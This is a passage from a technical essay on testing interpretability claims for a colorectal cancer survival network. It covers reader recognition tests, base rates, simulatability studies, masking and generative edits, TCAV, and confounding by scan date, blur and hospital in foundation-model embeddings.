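| 50%, as in the test | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 995 | 4% |

The reader is equally skilled in every row. At 2%, the reader still finds 180 of the 200 TAF patches but also raises more than five times that many false alarms, so a researcher who used these answers to study survival would mostly be studying other tissue.

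The paper reports only overall accuracy, which doesn't show how serious this problem is. An accuracy of 90% could also come from a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99%. If 2% of patches were TAF, 62% of the accepted patches would then be TAF, instead of 16%. Even with no errors on the 100 non-TAF patches, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%, which would mean 294 false alarms in the 2% example.

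Readers may also behave differently when the feature is rare. The practice patches were half TAF too, and someone who expects every second patch to be TAF will probably accept doubtful ones more readily than someone who expects one in 50. Pathologists also normally see the surrounding tissue, which should help them rule out some false alarms. But whole cases can be hard to score too. When pathologists in the 2023 study judged whether TAF was widespread, their agreement had a kappa of 0.69, compared with roughly 0.87 for single patches here, assuming each pathologist accepted about half of them.

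### Different names can fit the same test

Tumor directly touches fat in 63 of the 100 TAF test patches and in none of the 100 other patches. A reader who accepted only patches with contact would therefore get 163 of 200 right, or 81.5%. All five readers did better, so they must have learned something broader than direct contact.

The readers' scores put a lower bound on how much broader. The lowest-scoring reader got 174 patches right. At most 100 of those were non-TAF patches, so at least 74 were TAF patches, including at least 11 of the 37 without contact. By the same reasoning, the highest-scoring reader accepted at least 28 of those 37.

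But only those 37 patches in the test distinguish "touching fat" from "close to fat". A score of 81.5% would probably also have looked like a success, and people might then have accepted the narrower name.

An even simpler rule, accepting any patch with a lot of fat, could do better than either. A reader could ignore the tumor cells because every patch came from a tumor-containing region. If, hypothetically, 95 of the TAF patches and five of the others had that much fat, this rule would score 95%. The published results don't rule out those counts. A reader could therefore score over 80% by looking for "fat", "tumor close to fat" or "tumor touching fat", although these suggest quite different biology.

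### Odd-one-out and naming tests

Other studies don't require readers to learn a boundary. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the clusters from ACE in two experiments with 30 participants each. In the first, participants picked the image that didn't belong from a set of six. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts that people had labeled by hand, compared with 17% for guessing. The hand-labeled concepts are a useful benchmark, but the questions were so easy that they could hardly distinguish good clusters from excellent ones. ACE had also discarded all but the most typical members of each cluster.

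In the second experiment, participants saw four image segments from a single cluster and four random segments, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the cluster 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". People agreed much more about which segments belonged together than about what to call them. The TAF readers never had to produce a name, so their high scores don't show that they would have agreed on one.

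People choosing between a few options can also succeed by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed this with a common test of single features in vision models. Participants see images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. As a control, the researchers replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information about the feature. Participants still scored 60.0% on one network's features and 53.6% on another's, where guessing would give 50%, apparently because they had learned what the feature wasn't. Participants in the TAF test could have used the same shortcut, because its non-TAF patches were random.

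The same study tried two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong options. Participants either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image or described the feature in their own words. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median location scores for six models ranged from 71 to 86. A reader's sense of having understood a feature is a poor substitute for a test, since participants felt most confident about features from DINOv2, the model that came last on both location and agreement between descriptions.

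*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) connects naming with recognition more closely by testing whether people can apply a name they have just given. Its 21 participants studied five images that strongly activated a feature and wrote down what they thought it was. They then predicted how strongly it would respond in each of 16 squares in ten new images. But the experiment covered only two features, and the researchers removed responses from people whose descriptions of both were missing or very vague, such as "an object part", although a test of recognizability should count those as failures.

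Recognition rates are easier to interpret when we know how often people see a feature that isn't there. Limpijankit and colleagues also gave their art historians 50 artworks with three visual concepts each. Up to two of these came from the model's top concepts for the artwork, and the rest were random concepts that weren't active in it. The historians, who didn't know which were which, saw at least some trace of 83% of the model's concepts and 30% of the random ones. The 83% is therefore less impressive than it would look on its own.

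### Predicting the model's output

A harder test is whether an explanation helps people predict the first model's output on new images. *ConSim* (2025) defines this property, simulatability, as how correctly and efficiently a user can predict a method's results. People's predictions are scored against the model's output, so a feature that they recognize easily but that has nothing to do with the model shouldn't help them.

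The design that later image studies have built on comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, who recruited 1,150 participants. During training, participants saw images together with the model's predictions, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for new images with no heatmaps to help them. One comparison group trained without any explanation, and another trained with an uninformative map. In the third and last session, they predicted the model's output correctly this often:

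| Task | No explanation | Uninformative map | Six heatmap methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 61.4% | 67.9% to 84.1% |
| Types of leaf | 78.6% | 80.2% | 79.5% to 86.3% |
| Photographs that the model often misclassified | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% to 62.6% |

Heatmaps helped most in the first task, where the model relied on the background instead of the animal, because a map that highlights snow or grass makes this easy to see. They helped little or not at all in the third task, where knowing which parts of the image the model used apparently wasn't enough.

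Groups of similar image regions might provide information that the heatmaps lack. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) used the same benchmark to test a method that breaks image crops down into shared concepts. The method significantly improved people's predictions in two of the three tasks. This result is encouraging for cluster-based explanations in general, but CRAFT's concepts come from the activations of the model being explained, while TAF came from a separate similarity model.

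Design details matter a lot in these studies. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports that people correctly predicted a model's output 98.3% of the time for beer reviews and 86.7% for news articles, versus 83.3% and 78.3% with an older concept method. But these participants used the explanations while predicting. Colin and colleagues warned in 2021 that an explanation used this way can give away the answer without teaching people anything about the model. For example, a concept like "terrible taste" practically reveals the predicted rating.

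Even people who predict well may have the wrong explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify abstract curves. The AI classified each curve by whether one short stretch of it contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted that stretch with varying accuracy. Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then judged 20 more.

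With fully accurate heatmaps, participants were right 69% of the time on average, and 23 of the 51 got at least 80% right. Of those 23, only 12 described the rule correctly, while nine described a wrong pattern and two found none. Some may have learned the rule but struggled to put it into words, which is probably harder for abstract curves than for tissue. Still, the result is a reason not to treat accurate predictions as proof that a name is right.

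People's own ratings were even less informative. When the heatmap overlapped the right stretch by only 55%, predictions were correct 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, yet 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) showed 50 people lists of concepts that models had used to classify images and asked whether each classification was likely to be right. When averaged for each model, these judgments tended to be slightly less favorable for the more accurate models.

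For TAF, a prediction study could show readers pairs of tumor patches and ask which one the first model scored higher. One group would learn about TAF first, while another would see the same training patches and scores without the explanation. The most informative pairs would be those in which both patches contain fat, because readers couldn't answer by just picking the patch with fat. If the first group did better, that would show that the explanation helps people predict the scores, but the model might still be responding to something that usually accompanies TAF.

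### What a stronger test would include

The most obvious improvement is to recruit readers who had no part in the original study, preferably both pathologists from several hospitals and people without training in pathology. The results should give sensitivity and specificity separately for each reader.

The test should also reflect how often the feature occurs. If TAF makes up 2% of patches, a test would need 5,000 patches to include 100 with TAF, which is a lot for a reader to review. It takes less work to keep 100 TAF patches, add 1,000 random patches from outside the cluster, and use the error rates to calculate how the reader would perform at the natural frequency. If a reader raises no false alarms on the 1,000, their underlying false-alarm rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Practice patches should also have a realistic mix, so that readers don't learn to expect TAF half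 the time.

Random patches alone would still make the test too easy, so it should include look-alikes, such as fat without tumor, tumor beside muscle, inflamed fat, ganglia, and mucin touching fat. Because k-means puts some of these in the TAF cluster, pathologists should make a second answer key by applying the written definition without seeing the cluster labels. Scores against both keys would show whether readers had learned the algorithm's cluster or the feature its name describes.

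Finally, some readers should get only the written name, with no example patches. One group could look for "tumor cells close to fat", another could look for "tumor cells touching fat", and a third could learn from examples alone. If the first name describes the cluster well, the first group should do nearly as well as the third.

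## Testing whether the first model relies on the feature

If someone replaced the trained survival network with an untrained copy with random weights, k-means would still produce cluster 72, because it uses the second model's embeddings. Pathologists would still describe tumor cells beside fat, and readers would still recognize them in new patches. Only the patch scores would change. The only evidence that links TAF to the first model is therefore a correlation from the scoring step.

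Finding the same correlation in another network doesn't show that the first model relies on the feature. Reitsam and colleagues examined risk scores for over 4,000 colorectal cancer patients and found that tumors touching fat were more common in the high-risk group. But high scores also went with poorly differentiated tumors and heavy budding, so the fat could still be incidental. Researchers have to alter the feature and see whether the score changes.

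### Scoring the clusters with a randomized model

The untrained copy would also be a useful control. Researchers could keep the clusters fixed and rescore every patch using the first model with 100 different sets of random weights, recording TAF's rank among the 200 clusters each time.

If every cluster were equally likely to have an extreme average, TAF would come out highest or lowest in about one run in 100. It would probably do so more often, because laboratory processing dissolves fat and leaves fat cells as white gaps with thin outlines. Even a random network may respond to so much white. If TAF had an extreme average in 30 of the 100 runs, its top rank in the trained network would be much less impressive, though its lead over the next cluster might still be unusually large. To compare leads, researchers would have to divide each network's scores by their standard deviation, because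 random weights give scores on an arbitrary scale.

The R-squared values need this control too, because the cluster shares might account for much of a random network's output. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a similar problem with heatmaps, some of which looked alike for a trained network and a randomized one.

A clear difference between the trained and random networks would show that TAF's high score depends on training, but not which part of a TAF patch the trained network responds to.

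### Removing or swapping a cluster's patches

The simplest intervention is to delete every TAF patch from a case and recompute the case score. For the 2021 network, this adds nothing to what the patch scores already show. As long as the network averages its patches, removing a cluster with share s and average score m from a case with score S gives a new score of (S − s·m) / (1 − s). Deleting patches that score above the case's average therefore always lowers the case score, whatever they look like.

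Swapping patches makes a fairer comparison than deleting them because it lets researchers hold part of the tissue constant. In the earlier example, TAF made up 10% of the patches and the case scored −0.084. Replacing the TAF patches with patches from cluster 96, which shows similar tumor without fat, lowers the score to 0.10 × 0.74 + 0.90 × (−0.40) = −0.286. This result is still arithmetic on the patch scores.

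Removing patches can reveal more in attention-based models, because the attention weights must add up to 1. If the TAF patches held half of the attention, the case would score 1.18. Deleting them would shift their attention to the other patches and lower the score to −0.40, a drop of 1.58 instead of 0.316.

*CAR-MIL* (2026) uses a version of this test to check whether attention reflects importance. Removing the most relevant patches first steadily lowered the model's confidence, as expected. That is useful evidence for an attention-based model. But for a model that averages patch scores, removing the highest-scoring patches first must lower the average at every step, so a steady decline would not be evidence.

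Tsai, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Histopathology images predict multi-omics aberrations and prognoses in colorectal cancer patients*, hid regions of a slide and measured how much the model's performance fell. They then used another model to identify the tissue in the most important patches, with fat as one of the possible types. For overall survival in stage I and II cancer, they linked a worse outcome to tumor cells, the stroma around them, and tumor cells interacting with smooth muscle, but not to fat. This is only weak evidence against TAF, because the network and the patients were different.

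To test reliance, researchers should measure how much the network's output score changes when a feature is hidden, rather than how much its performance falls. A network can rely on a feature that makes its predictions worse. For example, if it wrongly treats all inflammation as a good sign, hiding inflamed tissue could make its predictions more accurate.

### Masking the fat or the tumor

Removing whole patches can't separate the fat from the tumor cells next to it. Masking can, if someone first outlines the two tissues within each patch. The most informative design scores four versions of the same patch. These scores are invented to show how it would work:

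| | Fat visible | Fat masked |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor visible | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Tumor masked | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The fat adds 2.0 points to the score when the tumor is visible, but only 0.4 when the tumor is masked. The difference of 1.6 points depends on having both tissues in the patch, as the name "tumor cells close to fat" suggests. If the fat added 2.0 points in both rows, "fat" would be a better name. If it added almost nothing in either row, the name would describe the cluster but not what the network uses.

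The same approach could test whether contact matters. Researchers could cover the narrow strip where tumor meets fat, then cover a strip of the same size elsewhere in the patch. If covering the first strip changed the network's output much more, that would suggest the network responds to contact or to something else at the boundary. Comparing the scores of TAF patches with and without direct contact would be an easier first step because it would take only one pass through the network, though it wouldn't be an intervention.

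Ghorbani and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the concepts from ACE, using 1,000 new photographs from their 100 classes. They cut each photograph into segments and assigned each segment to its most similar concept. Then they removed or added concepts in order of importance. When they removed the top five, the classifier misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. When they started from nothing and added the top five, the classifier recovered about 80% of its original accuracy. They also tried random and reversed orders, to check that the effect didn't come simply from losing parts of the image.

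A third test used blank images with segments from a class's four most important concepts placed on them at random. In 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier named the right class for more than 80% of these images, and in over half the classes it was right more than 40% of the time. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The classifier could label an image "zebra" from a patch of skin, without legs or a head.

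A concept can be important to a classifier, and so help explain it, even if it is a poor way to define the class. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them.

### Editing one attribute with a generative model

Masking works badly for attributes that have no outline, such as the size of cell nuclei or the density of the stroma. For these, researchers can use a generative model to make a counterfactual, a new version of the image with just one attribute changed.

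Google's method for this is StylEx, which *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced. It builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator whose internal settings often control separate visual properties, such as whether an animal's mouth is open. It works as follows:

1. Train an encoder and a generator to reproduce the classifier's images, while a third network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.
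2. During training, penalize any difference between the classifier's output on the original and its output on the copy. This forces the generator to preserve details that matter to the classifier.
3. Raise and lower each setting across many images and measure the average change in the classifier's output.
4. Keep the setting with the largest effect, set aside the images that it explains, and search the rest for the next one. Ignore settings that push the output the same way whether raised or lowered.

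The main test counted how often changing up to ten settings reversed the classifier's decision, on 1,000 images per classifier:

| Classifier | Without the classifier in training | With the classifier in training |
|---|---|---|
| Retina: diabetic swelling or not | 0% | 100% |
| Leaf: healthy or sick | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Face: perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |

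The retina result matters most for pathology. Without the classifier's guidance, the generator left out the subtle signs of disease, so the classifier classified every generated image as healthy. A tissue generator trained only for realism could likewise lose the details that a survival network uses. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten settings was seldom enough to reverse the classifier's decision, but changing 40 reversed 94% of decisions.

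In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks with photographs of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. They used only classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, since there is little point in explaining a model that has learned nothing. A setting counted as affecting an image if it moved the prediction by more than 0.15. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then interpreted the changes:

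| Edit | Prediction that rose | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Spokes in the lens | Cataract | Known sign |
| Thicker, denser eyeliner | Low hemoglobin | Probably a stand-in for the patient's sex |
| Paler eyelid edge | Poor blood sugar control | Possibly a sign of gland disease; needs study |
| Change in X-ray exposure | Abnormal X-ray | Possibly the portable machines used for sicker patients |

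The eyeliner result shows why editing is useful. A cluster of eyes with eyeliner might score high because the people in it tend to be women of reproductive age, who often have low hemoglobin. Changing the eyeliner on the same eye raised the score, which is much better evidence that the classifier uses the makeup. It doesn't show whether makeup affects blood, and Lang and colleagues stress that their method doesn't establish causes of disease.

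Editing images doesn't remove the problem of naming features. The experts could sometimes see that an image had changed but couldn't describe or explain how. The paper describes even the exposure effect inconsistently. The abstract attributes "abnormal" predictions to underexposure, while the results section attributes them to overexposure, which it says makes the image darker.

An edit may also change more than the named attribute. The generator learns to reproduce the classifier's output, so an edit that visibly adds eyeliner might also add a faint pattern that the classifier detects and people don't. One could check this by drawing the eyeliner on by hand and scoring the photograph again. For TAF, the equivalent would be to paste real fat from another part of the same slide beside the tumor cells.

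StyleGAN works best on standardized images, such as X-rays, and Lang and colleagues warn that it can work less well when backgrounds and poses vary. Tissue patches may be harder for it because they have no fixed layout. For tissue, *SCALE* instead changes the features of its sparse autoencoder. To choose a feature, it weights each feature's activation by the model's attention, averages it over the slides in each class, and looks at the difference between classes. That difference is only a correlation, so testing whether the model relies on the feature requires changing the feature and running the model again.

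### Edited images that the model never saw in training

All of these edits can produce images unlike anything in the training data. The survival network learned from real tissue, so nothing in its training determined how it should score a patch with a flat gray hole. If the score drops after masking the fat, the cause might be the missing fat or the gray hole. Masking the tumor adds another problem: the tumor finder passes on only tumor regions, so the network has rarely seen fat alone.

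Stronger interventions tend to carry more of this risk. Deleting whole patches leaves the remaining pixels unchanged but can't isolate the fat. A generated edit can isolate one attribute, but Lang and colleagues found that large edits sometimes produced unrealistic images. Small edits are safer but may be too small for people to see.

Researchers can reduce the risk by filling the masked area in several ways, for example with white, blurred tissue and real stroma, and checking that the scores agree. They can also mask an irrelevant area of the same size and subtract the effect of doing so. Finally, they can pass the edited patches through the second model. If a patch without its fat lands near the center of a cluster of ordinary tumor, it at least resembles real tissue, but if it lands far from every centroid, its score is probably unreliable.

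If an edit makes images look unnatural, accuracy that stays high is easier to interpret than accuracy that drops. The classifier still picked the right class out of 1,000 for the stitched zebra images, and their very unnatural look can hardly explain that. A drop in accuracy on the same images could have had many causes.

### Testing a concept inside the network

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) avoids editing images by changing the network's internal activations instead. The method comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, and ACE uses it to rank concepts. It has five steps:

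1. Collect patches that show a concept, such as low-grade tumor, and a set of random patches.
2. Pass both sets through the first model and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing toward the concept.
4. For each patch of a given class, such as ER-positive, calculate how fast the output for that class would rise if the activations moved slightly along v. This is g · v, where g is the gradient, which lists how fast the output rises with each activation.
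5. Report the fraction of those patches for which g · v is positive.

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and four patches have gradients (1, 0.5), (−1, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0.1, −0.05), the values of g · v are 1.0, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.02. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The first patch is 50 times as sensitive as the last, but they count equally. A high score therefore means the effect is consistently positive, though it may be tiny.

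If the 2021 colorectal network's patch score is b · h, the TCAV score on its final embeddings can only be 0 or 1, because the gradient is b for every patch and b · v never changes sign. Researchers would need to use an earlier layer or report the size of b · v.

Gamble and colleagues used TCAV on their breast cancer models, in one of its first applications to pathology. Breast specialists suggested six concepts: high-grade tumor, low-grade tumor, invasive lobular carcinoma (whose cells often grow in lines), ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer still confined to the milk ducts), scar-like stroma near the tumor, and immune cells within the tumor. The researchers sampled at least 100 patches per concept from regions that pathologists had outlined. For each test, they trained 20 linear classifiers on different samples of concept and random patches, then measured the scores on 500 patches known to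 be positive or negative for each protein.

| Protein | Concepts linked more to positive predictions | Concepts linked more to negative predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ER | Low grade | Immune cells |
| PR | Low grade, lobular, in situ, scar-like stroma | High grade |
| HER2 | None highlighted | Low grade, lobular |

Most of this matches what pathologists already knew. Heatmaps for the same models partly agreed, since they highlighted low-grade tumor and lines of tumor cells in patches predicted to be positive for ER and PR. TCAV is closer to a test of reliance than a cluster average, because it uses the first model's gradients. But the vector for a concept also reflects whatever usually accompanies that concept. If patches with immune cells tend to contain high-grade tumor, the "immune cells" direction will partly represent high grade.

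The six concepts also left out fat, although four of the clusters with high ER and PR predictions contained a lot of it. They left out mucin too, so TCAV alone wouldn't have exposed the models' apparent mistake on mucinous tumors. But the team clustered only invasive cancer, so the clusters couldn't show how the models treat cancer that is still in the ducts. Gamble and colleagues suggest using clusters to generate hypotheses and TCAV to test them. For TAF, the concept examples would be patches from cluster 72, and the comparison would be tumor patches without fat, so that the vector doesn't simply point toward tumor.

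The concept vector also needs checking. In *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI*, de la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues (2026) applied TCAV to models that use drone images to predict where aquatic insects live. Instead of training a linear classifier to find the vector, they used a newer version of TCAV that takes the difference between the average activations of the concept patches and the random patches, which makes the scores more consistent. They also checked that representative concepts were separable from random patches and that moving along a concept's vector made the network more likely to recognize that concept. If a vector for fat failed those checks, its TCAV score for survival would be meaningless.

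### Checking proposed names against a neuron

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, which tests names by generating images from them, applies clustering inside the first model. Ji and colleagues first discard neurons without a clear preference, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times their median.

Generating images from a name is a more direct check than a regression on cluster shares, because the researchers choose the input and observe the first model's response. But the average success rate of 86% is somewhat inflated, because the method discards names that score below the mean before averaging. Without selection, clustering or verification, the average was 46%.

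Even if a neuron responds to a name, the network's decisions may not depend on it. Ji and colleagues tested for this dependence by switching off single neurons. One neuron in a standard photograph classifier responded mainly to cats' eyes, and switching it off reduced accuracy mostly for cats and their relatives. To make the same argument about TAF, researchers would need to find the part of the survival network that responds to generated patches of tumor beside fat, switch it off, and show that the scores of real TAF patches fall much more than the scores of other patches.

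### Predicting directly from the clusters

Researchers can avoid the question of reliance by making the clusters the predictor's inputs, as Krogue and colleagues did for lymph nodes. Yamamoto, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2019) had already done this in *Automated acquisition of explainable knowledge from unannotated histopathology images* to predict whether prostate cancer would return after surgery.

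They took one large slide image from each of 100 patients and cut it into patches. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, turned the patches into embeddings, and k-means grouped them into 100 clusters. To calculate a cluster's impact score, they took the fraction of patches from patients whose cancer returned early that fell in the cluster, and divided it by the sum of that fraction and the same fraction for the other patients. A cluster with 3% of the first group's patches and 1% of the second's would score 0.75. A second autoencoder processed the same tissue at higher magnification, and they discarded patches for which the two magnifications indicated opposite outcomes. They then used the number of remaining patches in each cluster as inputs for prediction.

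The team tested this on 742 other patients from the same hospital and 95 from two other hospitals. The comparison was the Gleason score, pathologists' standard grade for prostate cancer. These are the AUCs for recurrence within a year:

| Predictors | Same hospital | Two other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Gleason score | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Clusters, lasso regression | 0.804 | 0.810 |
| Clusters, support vector machine | 0.820 | 0.845 |
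| Clusters and Gleason score, support vector machine | 0.842 | 0.882 |

The clusters did better than the Gleason score in both groups. The outside group had only 95 patients, so its intervals were wide (0.76 to 0.93 for the support vector machine and 0.55 to 0.89 for the Gleason score), but it is encouraging that the result held up at other hospitals without retraining.

The lasso version is also easy to explain. Lasso is a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and each remaining coefficient gives the exact effect of a cluster's count on the prediction. Nobody needs to estimate how well the clusters match a hidden model's scores, because there is no hidden model at that stage. The support vector machine was somewhat more accurate, but its settings suggest that it used curved boundaries, in which case no single coefficient describes a cluster's effect.

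The step from images to clusters is still unexplained. The autoencoder determines which patches count as alike, and the high-magnification filter uses 1,568 unnamed features. A pathologist on the team described representative images for 20 of the 100 clusters. The clusters linked to recurrence mostly showed aggressive cancer, as expected, but one showed dense stroma without cancer cells. Of the ten linked to no recurrence, eight showed loose stroma without cancer. Stroma outside the tumor isn't part of the Gleason score, so this may be a real discovery, but the label "loose stroma" could be as incomplete as "tumor beside fat".

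Predicting from clusters also produces a new model with its own predictions and mistakes, so it can't explain why the 2021 colorectal network gave a particular patient a high score. Even when a cluster certainly affects the prediction, people may not be able to say exactly what the cluster contains. Krogue and colleagues acknowledge that each of their clusters may combine several kinds of tissue, so that no precise definition fits every patch.

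## Finding clusters that reflect scanners, hospitals or image faults

Even if an edited image shows that the first model relies on a feature, that feature may have nothing to do with the disease. Slides differ in how a laboratory cut and stained them, which machine scanned them and how well the machine focused. Any of these can become a confounder, which can enter an explanation at three points:

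1. The first model learns it, as with the new scanner's color tint in the earlier example.
2. The second model groups by it. Patches of the same tissue then fall into different clusters because they came from different hospitals.
3. The readers give it a biological name. Pathologists describe the tissue in a cluster, although its patches score high because of how someone scanned them.

### The scan-date episode

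Krogue and colleagues scanned the Graz slides for their lymph node model stage by stage, so most of the node-negative (stage II) cases in the development set were scanned before the node-positive (stage III) ones. When an early version of the model reached a very high AUROC on the development set, they investigated and found that it gave uniformly lower predicted probabilities of spread to cases scanned before a certain date. This happened even among node-negative cases alone, where the correct answer was always the same.

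Krogue and colleagues reviewed their notes on the scanning operation, checked the scanner settings and image metadata, and looked at slides from before and after the date, but found nothing that could explain the change. Tumor grade, depth of invasion and the other clinical variables didn't differ between the earlier and later cases either. They dropped every development case scanned before the date, then used only some of the remaining stage III cases to keep the classes balanced.

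Pathologists can't name a feature they can't see, so clustering and naming alone could easily have missed the effect of scan date. Suppose a late scan adds one point to every patch score, and the second model doesn't respond to whatever changed. If half the patches in every cluster come from late scans, every cluster's average rises by 0.5 and the clusters stay in the same order. The pathologists describe the tissue correctly, but the effect of the date appears only as unexplained variation in scores within clusters.

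The result is worse if the scan date is linked to the tissue. If late scans supply 80% of the patches in one cluster and 20% of those in another, the first cluster gains 0.8 points and the second gains 0.2. Readers would attribute the 0.6-point difference to the visible tissue.

This matters for TAF because the 2021 survival network was trained on scans from the same Graz archive, made with the same model of scanner. In its training set, 26% of stage II patients and 48% of stage III patients died of their cancer. If the scans were made in the same order, a late scan would have helped predict a patient's risk. The main text of the 2021 paper reports no comparison by scan date. However, the network also ranked patients by risk within each stage, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.68. Scan date couldn't have helped with that if it only reflected stage, so it is unlikely to account for most of the network's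 accuracy, though it could still have shifted individual scores.

Some confounders are easier to anticipate. By definition, stage II colorectal cancer includes only tumors that have grown deep into or through the bowel wall (T3 or T4), while stage III includes tumors of any depth that have reached the lymph nodes. In a collection of stage II and III cases, every shallower tumor has therefore reached the lymph nodes. A model could learn that shallow tumors are more likely to spread, when they are actually less likely to. Krogue and colleagues excluded the shallower tumors from the Graz data for this reason.

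### A cluster of blurred patches

Readers can catch an image fault if it is visible. In the 2021 study, they saw that cluster 122 was out-of-focus, mostly low-grade tumor. In the ten-cluster regression, a higher share of this cluster was associated with a lower risk score in both validation sets, with a coefficient of −0.13 in the first (p < 0.001) and −0.29 in the second (p = 0.187).

The second result is inconclusive, but it doesn't contradict the first. A coefficient of −0.29 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 0.22, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.71 to 0.14 and includes the first estimate. The standard error was much smaller in the first set, at most 0.04. Only a small part of that difference is due to the second set having fewer cases. The rest is probably because the cluster's share varied much less among the later cases, perhaps because few of them had many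 blurred patches.

The patch scores also suggest that the blur was concentrated in relatively few slides. Scores in clusters 122 and 144 have a similar spread, but the 95% interval for the average is 0.33 wide for cluster 122 and 0.08 wide for cluster 144. Wulczyn and colleagues resampled whole slides to get these intervals, so the fourfold difference in width means, very roughly, that cluster 122's average comes from one-seventeenth as many independent slides.

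None of this shows that the network learned to treat blur as a good sign. The tissue alone could explain the low scores, since cluster 144 has similar tissue, no mention of blur and about the same score. Blur could lower a score by hiding details that would raise it, such as small groups of high-grade cells. Or the blurred slides might come from a batch of scans whose patients happened to live longer, which would make the blur a confounder.

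Researchers could test the first two explanations by blurring sharp patches and scoring them again. If the scores of patches from cluster 144 stayed the same, the tissue would be enough to explain cluster 122. If the scores of TAF patches fell a lot, blur would be hiding something the network uses, and a badly focused scan could make a high-risk patient appear to be at lower risk. To test the third explanation, they would need to compare the scan dates and outcomes of the blurred cases with those of the others.

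### How strongly embeddings encode the hospital

In recent tests, pathology foundation models strongly encoded which hospital a patch came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models on 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five medical centers. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings identified the center with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%.

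The center a patch came from also caused mistakes about the cancer type. De Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the label of the patches most similar to it. When it got the cancer type wrong, they checked where the misleading patches came from. For the model Phikon-v2, the closest ones came from the same center as the misclassified patch more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

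*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reports a larger test of 20 pathology encoders on 20,400 lymph node patches with and without tumor. The test excluded patches from the same slide, which would have made the hospital too easy to recognize. The encoders still identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across hospitals) of 0.91 to 1.00. DINOv2, which learned from ordinary photographs, scored 0.91. The 2021 study's similarity model also learned from photographs, and the DINOv2 result suggests that such training doesn't prevent the problem.

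An encoder can reveal the hospital and still group patches mainly by tissue. To find out which matters more, Grisi and colleagues measure two distances for each patch. One, d_T, is the average distance to the five nearest patches that show the same tissue but come from another hospital. The other, d_H, is the average distance to the five nearest patches that show different tissue but come from the same hospital. The margin is

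(d_H − d_T) / (d_H + d_T)

If d_T is 0.3 and d_H is 0.2, the margin is −0.1 / 0.5, or −0.2. A negative margin means the patch is closer to different tissue from its own hospital than to the same tissue from another hospital. Across the 20 encoders, the median margin ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and it was negative for seven of them. For UNI2-h, the encoder used in Le's thesis, the median was slightly positive, but 37% of patches had a margin of zero or below. Le's patients all came from Helsinki, so differences between hospitals couldn't affect that analysis, but differences between scanning batches could.

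The most direct evidence comes from Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. They ran k-means on Phikon-v2 embeddings of lymph node patches from five Dutch hospitals. The adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the known labels was 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for presence of cancer. Patches from the three hospitals that used the same model of scanner formed a single cloud, while patches from the other two, each with a different scanner, formed separate clouds.

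Phikon-v2 is one of the encoders most affected by this problem. The test used at most ten clusters, but with 200, k-means might separate patches by both tissue and hospital, giving one cluster for tumor at hospital A and another for tumor at hospital B. Each cluster's share would be smaller than that of a shared tumor cluster and would partly indicate where the patient was treated. If patients at hospital A lived longer for any reason, its tumor cluster would look like a favorable feature. Taking each exemplar from a different patient wouldn't expose this, because all 15 patients could come from the same hospital.

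Further training can reduce clustering by hospital. After Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned Phikon-v2, its clusters matched cancer with an index of 0.67 and hospitals with an index of 0.01, even though none of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning. The team works mainly at Waiv, a company that develops such models, and had not published its training method by September 2026.

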